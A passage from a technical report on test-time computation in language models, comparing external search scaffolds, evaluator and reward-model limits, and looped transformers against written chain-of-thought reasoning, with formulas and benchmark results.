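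These statements show that Deep Think runs lines of reasoning in parallel and that the lines can affect one another. They don't specify how many lines it runs, whether a separate evaluator scores them, or how it produces the final answer. Deep Think could choose one line by vote or score, but Google's references to combining ideas suggest that a model reads several drafts and writes a new answer from them. Merging drafts this way can join the good first half of one proof to the good second half of another, but it can also introduce a mistake that none of the drafts contained.

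Google DeepMind has disclosed more about Aletheia, a mathematics research system built on Deep Think. In the company's diagram (Google DeepMind, 2026), a generator passes a candidate solution to a verifier. If the verifier approves the solution, the system outputs it. If the solution needs small corrections, it goes to a reviser and then back to the verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. This is a documented search with a generator and an evaluator, although the evaluator is apparently a language model rather than a proof assistant.

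Several companies also offer groups of agents:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has an "ultra mode" that coordinates several agents in parallel, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Rolls Out ChatGPT Work Powered by Latest Model GPT 5.6*.
- OpenAI (2026) also has a test feature that lets GPT-6.1 Sol delegate work to other agents within a single request.
- Google's /swarm, a preview feature, turns one prompt into a team of agents. International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet* reports that users can give the strongest model the design and code review while other agents build and test changes in parallel.
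- DeepSeek's "Super-agent" design has a router that assigns tasks to workers and collects their results. The public version is a research prototype, as Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* explains.

These descriptions are mostly about dividing up work. Giving each agent a different part of a job isn't search, because it produces one plan in several pieces rather than several plans to compare. The agents may well try alternatives and discard some, especially when they review each other's code, but the companies don't describe a procedure for ranking the alternatives.

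Dividing the work can also produce a worse plan than a simple search. Suppose a scaffold gives each leg of the delivery route to a different agent and joins their answers. Each agent would choose the fastest road for its own leg, which gives the 57-minute route. A scaffold that sampled ten whole routes could choose a faster one.

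## What has external search added to capability, and what limits it?

External search can greatly raise a model's success rate when a program can reliably check each answer. Without a reliable check, generating more candidates still makes it more likely that one is right, but the system may not get better at identifying it. Difficulty identifying the right answer among the candidates limits most of the scaffolds researchers have tested.

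### Coverage and selection

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of producing a correct plan, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 5%, then 50 attempts give a coverage of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

The scaffold still has to choose one plan. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated plans are correct, and the scaffold's evaluator accepts every correct plan and 2% of wrong ones. It then accepts the 50 correct plans and 19 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 72% of the accepted plans are correct. Generating more plans adds correct and wrong ones in the same proportion, so a scaffold that picks at random from the accepted plans will still be right only about 72% of the time.

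Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for this kind of scaffold:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the chance that a plan is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the evaluator accepts it, right or wrong. Here a is 0.05 and s is 0.069.

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance of returning a correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
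| 50 | 92% | 70% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 72% |

With ten attempts, this evaluator is nearly as good as a perfect one. With 200, its mistakes account for almost all the failures. Cutting its rate of false acceptance from 2% to 0.2% would raise the ceiling from 72% to 96%. The ceiling is also lower for harder problems. If the model found a correct plan in only 1% of attempts, the ceiling with the original evaluator would be 34%, because fewer of the accepted plans would be correct.

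Coverage rises more slowly than the simple formula predicts because real problems vary in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition questions from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model may not help much, since different models tend to fail on the same problems.

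### What repeated sampling achieved

The best-known early evidence comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on the same problems up to 10,000 times. The share of problems solved at least once kept growing with more attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt.

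Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for a total of $10.80. One attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

These results depend on a good evaluator. Brown and colleagues counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer with a new bug might not have. Even those tests were unreliable for 11.3% of the bugs, where they could give different results when run twice on the same code.

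On MATH, the scaffold had no tests to run, and most of the benefit disappeared. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority voting, a trained scorer, and a combination of the two, but the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why voting stops improving. Coverage only requires the model to produce the right answer at least once, but a vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one.

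A trained scorer could in principle find the rare right answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached correct answers on easier school problems, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them. So good solutions usually differed from bad ones in a way an evaluator could detect, but the evaluator they used missed it.

### Better judges, same gap

Newer models are much better at assessing answers, but they haven't closed the gap. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on coding and on tasks that require software tools. Coverage kept rising up to 16 attempts, but voting, scoring candidates one at a time, comparing them in pairs and using GPT-5 as an outside judge all fell short of it. Voting did best with few candidates but began to level off at 8 to 16. Comparison in pairs started lower but improved faster as candidates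 were added, so it might do better in larger searches.

Spending more computation on judging candidates also has limits. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, choose among candidate solutions to programming problems. Accuracy levelled off as the computation spent on comparing them increased. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a better way of arranging the comparisons raised peak accuracy by 8 percentage points over an earlier method, but the model's choices were still much less accurate than a perfect selector's.

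Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can then do worse than a single judgement. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and one judgement accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 82% of accepted answers are then correct. If a vote over many judgements accepts 95% of right answers but 30% of wrong ones, because most judges accept the same wrong answers, that share drops to 76%.

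Extra judgements lower the ceiling when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so a developer can't assume that adding judges is either safe or harmful. Iyengar instead fits the success formula to a small set of problems with known answers and uses it to decide how to divide the budget. This came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division in every comparison, while each fixed rule he tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one.

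### When a wrong answer has a cost

A wrong answer lowers an accuracy score no more than a missing answer does, but a program that passes its tests with a hidden bug may do more harm than one that fails them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much this matters by having models write short programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then checking that program with a much more thorough set.

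Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the first set of tests and fail the second. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt. This qualifies the finding that a cheap model with many samples can replace an expensive one. It can if the tests are thorough, but with weak tests, part of the apparent gain comes from incorrect programs that the tests miss.

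Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each undetected bug a penalty between 0 and 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they did not penalize computation. With a high enough penalty for bugs, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

Later attempts go mostly to harder problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. If an evaluator accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 98% of accepted answers are correct on a problem that the model solves half the time, but only about 5% are correct on one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts. The scaffold soon gets an answer accepted on the first problem and stops. On the second, it keeps trying until an answer passes, and that answer is almost always wrong.

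### Searching harder against an imperfect scorer

With accept-or-reject checks, more sampling usually stops helping at some point. More sampling can make the result worse when a scaffold picks the highest-scoring candidate, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain answers that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared best-of-N with beam search, which scores partial solutions and drops the weak ones. The experiments used a model from Google's PaLM 2 family on MATH, with up to 256 attempts per question. Beam search was clearly better with few attempts, but its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-N.

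Sorting the questions into five difficulty levels showed why. On the easiest two levels, beam search got worse with a larger budget. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level nothing helped much. Some of beam search's solutions received high scores even though they ended in meaningless repeated steps, and others did even though they were only one or two steps long.

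Choosing the method by question difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 attempts instead of 64. This figure excludes the computation needed to estimate difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues used 2,048 samples per question. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best method also depends on the generator and the scorer. With a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems.

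Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured the effect in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, they used a large scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller scorers to imitate it, used those to pick answers, and checked the true quality of the picks with the large one.

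To measure how strongly best-of-n selects, they used the KL divergence between the answers it returns and the ones the model normally gives:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. The distance is 0 for one candidate, 1.4 for 10, and only 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the distance, true quality followed

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement over an unselected answer, and α and β depend on the scorer. The first part of the formula is the gain from selection and the second is the damage from exploiting the scorer's errors. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls after that. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values, it would change like this:

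| Candidates | Distance | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

In this example, taking 60,000 candidates gives a worse answer than taking 10. The decline is slow because the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a developer who tries only a few hundred might never notice it. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using runs with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with 60,000, so it is more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

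Random error in the scores wouldn't produce a decline in quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Half of any gain in the score is then a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse among the highest-scoring answers, as when a flaw in the scorer inflates the scores of a few unusual answers.

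Gao and colleagues found that bigger scorers and more training data helped, but they had no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. They trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, again with a larger model supplying the true ratings. The achievable gain grew roughly as

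√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance from the model's normal answers. Once K is larger than log M, selecting more strongly brings no further gain. More data does raise the limit, but very slowly. Doubling the gain means making log M four times as large, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula assumes that all the information about quality comes from these comparisons. A scorer that can run a program or look up a fact has another source of information and isn't bound by it.

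### Search systems and the models that overtook them

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a search for the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9% on a set of puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, at $38.99 per puzzle. That score was the highest verified when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026.

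The system generated up to 29 candidates per puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some were produced from text, some from pictures of the grids, and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates and their reasoning, and the system submitted two answers, as the rules allow. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, for $1.90 per puzzle. The full system scored 20 percentage points higher for about 20 times the money, although some of the gain probably came from using three different models rather than from search.

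Land also published a breakdown of 167 test grids from the public puzzles. At least one candidate was right for 86% of them, and the system solved 77%. The judges missed a correct candidate 17 times, but they solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. On one grid, twelve candidates gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges included the correct answer in the two they submitted. They also solved a grid that every candidate had got wrong, by combining correct parts of several failed attempts.

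The judges did worst when a test grid introduced something missing from the examples. In one puzzle, water flowed downwards in every example, but the test grid also had walls that blocked it. Most candidates ignored the walls. A few handled them correctly, and the judges rejected those as outliers. The judges had the same incomplete examples as the generators, so reading 29 solutions didn't show them which rule the puzzle's designer intended.

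Land expected newer models to narrow his system's lead, which lasted only weeks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released later in February, reached 77.1% as a single model.

Google's AI co-mathematician investigates several approaches to a problem in parallel, uses software tools and requires its results to pass reviews. In May 2026, it solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, solved 19%. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, entered the problems itself so that the developers couldn't see them. The 23 included three that no previously tested system had solved.

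This is good evidence that the scaffold as a whole helped, but the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from trying several approaches and how much from the tools and reviews. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had corrected errors in many of the problems in the meantime, so the co-mathematician might have scored higher on the corrected version.

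Search can still help stronger models, since a scaffold can use the new model as its generator, but it can add less. If a model solves 98% of a test on its own, search can raise its score by at most two percentage points.

AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics are a different kind of achievement because the aim was to find something new rather than score well on problems with known answers. Besides its matrix-multiplication recipe, it has contributed to new *hardness of approximation* results, which are proofs that no efficient method can reliably get within a certain margin of the best solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions two problems where researchers used it for this: finding the shortest round trip through a set of points, and dividing a network into a given number of groups so that as many links as possible run between groups.

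An exact checker makes such a large search worthwhile. Suppose a generator succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, simple sampling has a 90% chance of success after about 23,000 attempts. If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, only about one in 200 accepted answers is correct.

AlphaEvolve's method doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

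### One model, two scaffolds

Software around a model can change its score greatly without comparing any plans. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, with the total cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
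|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the standard scaffold, which works with any company's model, Astra could carry information forward only by writing notes to itself. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI had designed for its own model. It preserved Astra's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize couldn't read, and condensed long conversations to make room for more. The scaffolds differed in how they managed context, not in how they generated or ranked plans.

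The effect may be this large because a player that loses the reasoning behind its moves has to work out the rules again. On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, and runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times faster overall. Setting reasoning to its lowest level reduced the score by 27 points with the standard scaffold but only 2 with the adapter.

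ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra used this to build its own planners and search programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and compared the program's predictions with what happened. Astra wrote this external search during the game, so a person didn't have to design it.

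Comparing models across different scaffolds can be misleading. Many news reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard scaffold. On the standard scaffold, Astra's best score was 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's.

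## Which approach gets more from the same computation?

Theoretical results that rest on some widely believed assumptions show that looping or writing can solve some problems, in which every step depends on the one before, that no realistic number of short independent attempts would solve. Experiments have to settle which of the two makes better use of the same computation, and few have compared them fairly. In the most direct comparison, on small language models, ordinary looping did worse than writing more text, but looping only on the tokens that benefited did better.

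### What a fixed number of layers can't do

An ordinary transformer does the same number of sequential steps on a long input as on a short one. Theorists place the problems it can solve in a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that wide, shallow circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, regardless of input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out what it takes to get beyond this class. One of their main examples was the problem that Gai and colleagues gave their scaffold, finding whether any path leads from one point to another in a network of links. For a network of n points, they showed that:

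- Looping is enough if the number of loops grows in proportion to log n.
- Written reasoning isn't enough if the number of tokens grows only in proportion to log n.
- Extra width isn't enough unless it grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The two negative results assume that the path problem lies outside TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

The looped model in the proof has 17 opening layers, two looped layers and one closing layer. As in the proof by Zhu and colleagues, each loop joins known paths end to end, which doubles the distance covered. A network of 1,024 points needs ten loops, which makes 17 + 2 × 10 + 1 = 38 layers. The model needs so few loops because it does a huge amount of work in each one, using n³ blank tokens as working space, which is over a billion tokens for 1,024 points.

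By the same arithmetic, an ordinary 32-layer model could in principle solve the problem for 128 points, since 18 + 2 × 7 = 32, and an 80-layer model could do so for about two billion. So the theory doesn't predict that a large model will fail on a network of ordinary size, though it could still fail if training never finds the parameters that would work.

Merrill and Sabharwal then trained ordinary transformers to keep track of five objects through a series of shuffles. They recorded n, the longest series that a model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. For models with d layers and a width of 512, the results fitted

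d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

and for models with six layers and a width of w, they fitted

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

Both formulas give about 23 shuffles for a model with six layers and a width of 512. Doubling its width raises that to about 30, while adding five layers raises it to about 48. This is evidence that depth helps with serial problems. But the extra layers had their own parameters, so it doesn't show that repeating a layer helps as much as adding a new one.

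### Fewer rounds, but not always less work

Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, compared looping with written reasoning by treating a calculation as a diagram. Each intermediate result is a point, with arrows leading to it from the results it depends on. The diagram's *size* is its number of points, and its *depth* is the length of its longest chain of arrows. They proved that written reasoning can complete the calculation in a number of steps proportional to the diagram's size, while a looped model needs a number of loops proportional only to the diagram's depth.

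In the delivery problem, written reasoning would need about twelve steps, one for each running total, while a looped model would need about four loops, one for each leg. The looped model must be big enough to compute all the results at a given depth at once. The proof also allows a different model for each input length, which is more freedom than a real developer has.

Xu and Sato also describe a 2025 result by Saunshi and colleagues, who proved that a looped model with T loops can reproduce T steps of written reasoning. So, in theory, looping never needs more rounds than writing. This holds only if the written reasoning is deterministic, meaning the model always makes the same choice from the same text.

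Randomness can give written reasoning an advantage over looping. Suppose a planner wants to know how many of the 3.5 billion possible routes with twenty legs include at least one of a list of forbidden combinations, such as the motorway on leg three followed by the town streets on leg four. Counting them exactly could take far too long. A model that picks its tokens with some randomness can write out routes at random, check each one and estimate the total. Xu and Sato proved that written reasoning can get good estimates for some counting problems where a deterministic looped model cannot, with any practical number of loops.

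This result is less certain than the one about paths. It assumes that some counting problems can be approximated quickly only by using randomness, but many complexity theorists suspect that a fast deterministic method exists whenever a fast randomized one does. The looped model in the proof also has no source of randomness while it loops, whereas Geiping and colleagues' model starts each token from random noise.

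Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, trained models on four tasks that suit parallel work. These are the percentages they got right with different numbers of loops or written steps:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of shuffles | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
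| Finding whether a path exists | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Finding the fewest edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models needed far fewer rounds, but each loop processes the whole input again, while each written step adds only one token. Six loops were enough to combine 64 shuffles, so the looped model processed at least 6 × 64 = 384 positions. A chain of 32 written steps processes about 64 + 32 = 96. If each position took the same computation in both models, the looped one did about four times as much work.

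Xu and Sato argue that counting rounds is still fair when the concern is waiting time. A chip that writes one token at a time spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so it can often do a loop's extra arithmetic with little added delay. This is a reasonable argument about speed, but it doesn't make the total computation equal.

In another experiment, which tested the advantage of randomness, models had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. The model that reasoned in writing spread its answers fairly evenly over the valid colourings, while the looped model repeatedly produced a smaller group of them. This might matter for external search, because a scaffold gains little from a generator that keeps proposing the same plans.

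### Why short attempts don't add up to a long one

Independent samples add computation without letting one sample build on another. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed how badly this can fail in *Let Me Think!*. Their simplest example has two separate chains of linked points, numbered at random. The model is given one end of a chain and has to say which of two other endpoints belongs to the same chain.

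Suppose each step of reasoning reveals the neighbours of one point, and each chain has L links. Then L − 1 steps are enough to always get the right answer. With (L − 2)/2 steps or fewer, no method does better than a coin toss. A majority vote over a million such attempts does no better, because each attempt is no more accurate than a coin toss.

That proof uses a simplified picture of how a model reasons, but Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved a broader result about actual transformers, again assuming that path problems lie outside TC⁰. A single chain of thought can solve these problems if its length can grow as a fixed power of the number of points. If each chain has a fixed maximum length, a vote over many chains stays close to 50% accuracy, even if the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the number of points. The vote adds width but hardly any depth, because counting votes is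 a shallow computation.

Real problems often have forks, where a lucky attempt can succeed quickly. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on networks with a series of forks, each offering a short way, a long way and a dead end. A model trained to write only the shortest path couldn't see which way to turn, so it had to guess. Its chance of guessing right throughout was about

1 / (3 × 4^(d − 1)),

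where d is the number of sections in the network. For five sections, that is 1 in 768, so a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 1,770 attempts. For ten sections, it takes about 1.8 million. These figures assume a checker that recognises a valid path, so they give sampling its best chance.

A model trained to write out a complete search, including its wrong turns, solved the five-section networks every time in a single chain. For the same total number of tokens, one longer chain from this model always beat several shorter ones.

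Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on an easier version of the task. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning before they did better than guessing, partly because they used many of those tokens to describe their approach. Voting helped only after that point. But each increase in chain length helps less than the last, and Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that once a chain is long enough, it is better to use extra computation for more samples.

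This limit applies to independent attempts, not to every scaffold. A scaffold that works in rounds, such as the one Gai and colleagues analysed, can use each result to decide what to do next. Independent attempts are better suited to problems whose solutions are short, hard to spot and easy to check, such as a bug with a one-line fix in a program with thorough tests.

### The same model with two kinds of search

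Schultz and colleagues' work on board games provides the most direct comparison of search inside and outside a single model call. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on written records of games. Given a chess position, it writes out the legal moves, the estimated chance of winning with each, and its choice. It can also write the position that results from a move, so a search program can explore possible games without having the rules of chess built in.

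In the external version, ordinary code ran a Monte Carlo tree search and called the model to expand and score positions. The system's chess Elo rating rose steadily with more simulations per move.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The full search added 286 points to the model's rating, enough for it to score about 84% against the same model without search. Beyond 100 simulations, each doubling of the budget added about 50 points on average. The absolute ratings are less reliable than the differences between them, because Schultz and colleagues matched them to ratings for fast games, which their search was too slow to play. Search also helped in other games. In Connect Four, even the smallest search added 244 points.

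In what the paper calls internal search, the model writes out its search as text. It was trained further for this on a mixture in which 40% of the examples were search trees. The prompt specified how many moves to consider at each position and how many moves ahead to look, and the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. In one position, its first choice was a move to d6, but after writing out the replies, it found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move.

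Larger written trees made this version stronger too, but Schultz and colleagues give its ratings only as a graph and measure its budget in tokens, not model calls. The largest tree they tested was four moves wide and two moves deep, which is 4 + 16 = 20 positions after the starting one, while the smallest external search ran 100 simulations. The experiment shows that both kinds of search improve the same model, but not which kind gives more strength for the same computation. It also didn't test search in hidden states, because both versions wrote everything out. No published replication seems to give the two kinds of search equal budgets.

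### Paying in training or paying in search

A developer can also make a system stronger by training it for longer, so that it needs less search later. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) by training many agents to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. With ten times as much training computation, an agent needed only about one-fifteenth as much search computation to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single step.

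The better choice depends on how often people will use the system. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 units of computation to train and one unit to choose each move. Training it with 10,000 units instead would reduce the computation needed for each move to about 0.07 units. After about 9,600 moves, the agent would have saved as much computation as the extra training used. An agent that will play millions of games should therefore have more training, while one that has to find a single very good move should do more search.

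Snell and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, a small language model with extra test-time computation could beat a model 14 times as large, but only on questions that the small model sometimes got right without it. On the hardest questions, using the computation for training worked better.

### How search moves into the model

Search can also produce training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. At each position, its network suggested moves and a tree search explored them. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had tried most and to predict who would win. The improved network helped the next search find better moves, which provided better training data.

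*Distillation* means training a network to reproduce the results of a slower process. Leela Chess Zero does this by following AlphaZero's method, in which the network learns to predict what an external search would choose. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found inside Leela's network probably developed because of this training.

Further search can still help a model distilled from search, as the board-games experiment shows. The model learned its chess estimates from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches very deeply, so its rating of 2923 without search was already partly due to Stockfish's search. Running a new search with the model still added 286 points.

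AlphaZero's network learns the conclusions of a search. A language model can also learn to carry out the search itself. *Stream of Search*, a 2024 study, tested this on a number game similar to the Game of 24. One model learned from written searches that included dead ends and backtracking, while another learned only from correct solutions. The first solved about half of a set of new problems, and the second about a quarter.

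The path-finding experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues help explain the difference. Their model trained on shortest paths had no examples of wrong turns, so it hadn't learned how to continue after taking one. Examples of failed search are useful in training because they show how to recover from mistakes.

A model can also learn this behavior without seeing examples of it. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had learned to write direct paths, had it attempt many problems, and trained it further on the attempts that a checker confirmed were valid. After four rounds, its share of valid solutions on three-section networks rose from 21% to 92%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, because this training taught it to explore and backtrack.

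DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes the same effect at a much larger scale. DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct final answers without showing it how to search. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, and it began to check its work and try other approaches in its written reasoning.

The developers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, with poor results. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model can continue a text in a vast number of ways. Limiting the number of continuations tended to trap the search in poor solutions. The search also needed an evaluator for partial answers, which was hard to train. These results suggest that a scaffold that depends on scoring unfinished reasoning is harder to build for open-ended language than for board games, though the developers say they don't prove the method can't work.

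### What still has to stay outside

Even when a model runs its own search, it usually learns to do so using an outside check. Mirtaheri and colleagues used a program to confirm the paths, and DeepSeek's developers used rules to grade mathematical answers. Training can teach a model to imitate such a check, but the imitation may fail on unfamiliar problems. The real check remains useful after training, so a coding system still runs tests on a program that the model has classified as correct.

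Some information can't come from the model. If a bridge on the ring road closed this morning, the system has to look that up, because no amount of looping or writing will reveal it. The same applies to a laboratory result or the running time of a new program on a particular chip.

Another reason to keep part of the search outside the model is that a written search tree has to fit in the model's context window. Schultz and colleagues left out training examples whose trees had five moves at each position and a depth of three, because they were too long. These trees have only 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 positions after the first. An external program can keep thousands of positions in ordinary memory and give the model one at a time. It can also spread the work over many machines.

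Outside sampling still helped after reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's experiment, a majority vote over many answers raised accuracy on the same competition to 86.7%. The model had learned to search within each attempt, but separate attempts still contained different mistakes that a vote could correct.

### Loops and text on an equal budget

Most comparisons of looped and ordinary models match their parameters, training computation or computation per token. These comparisons don't show how an operator should use a larger test-time budget, because the ordinary model could use that budget to write more tokens. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares looped models with ordinary models that do this.

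You et al. trained several versions of the same pre-trained model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same reasoning examples. One version was an ordinary transformer, another looped through all its layers twice, like Ouro, and a third ran its middle 14 layers three times, like Huginn. They then let each version write between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens per answer and counted the arithmetic operations it used.

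On three years of AIME problems, the ordinary model gained 1.79 percentage points for each doubling of computation. The looped models gained 2.12 to 2.27 points but started from lower accuracy, and the ordinary model was more accurate wherever their computation budgets overlapped. For these models, using computation to write more tokens worked better than using it to repeat layers for each token.

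The likely reason is that most tokens didn't need a second pass. In the Ouro-style model, the extra loop made almost no difference to the prediction for 52% of tokens, made it worse for 22%, and improved it for only about a quarter. A calculation may depend on a few difficult tokens, but the fixed loop uses just as much computation on every routine word between them.

You et al. therefore built a model called TaH2, which decides after each pass whether to process a token again. During training, it runs an extra pass even on tokens where it would have stopped, to measure whether the prediction improves. Unlike Ouro's exit gate, TaH2's stopping rule learns from these measurements while the rest of the model is still training.

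The next table compares the versions when each could write up to 32,000 tokens. Computation is per token, relative to the ordinary model. The AIME scores are averages over the three years, and the last column averages ten tests of mathematics, code, science and tool use.

| Model with 1.7 billion parameters | Computation per token | AIME (%) | Ten tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 12.0 | 37.7 |
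| Ouro-style, two loops | 1.91 | 11.8 | 37.3 |
| Huginn-style, three loops of the middle layers | 1.90 | 13.3 | 38.2 |
| TaH2, up to two loops | 1.21 | 15.5 | 40.6 |
| TaH2, up to eight loops | 2.37 | 16.2 | 42.5 |

With the same computation per answer, TaH2 with up to two loops scored 15.4% on AIME, compared with 12.0% for the ordinary model, which had stopped improving at that budget. This is good evidence that selective looping can help a small model more than writing extra text does. Raising the limit to eight loops helped further but used nearly twice the computation per token.

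Operators would also notice drawbacks that an operation count doesn't capture. In a speed test, TaH2 used about 22% more computation per token than the ordinary model, but its answers took 30% to 34% longer. It also needs more computation to train. All of its training used worked examples, with reinforcement learning left for later work, so it's unclear whether its advantage would remain after the training that produces the strongest reasoning models.

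TaH2 also outscored the ordinary model at both 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, by an average of 3.2 and 2.4 points respectively across nine tests. The models had the same limit on output length but didn't use the same amount of computation, so the scores show that the method still helps in larger models, but not how much it helps when computation is equal.

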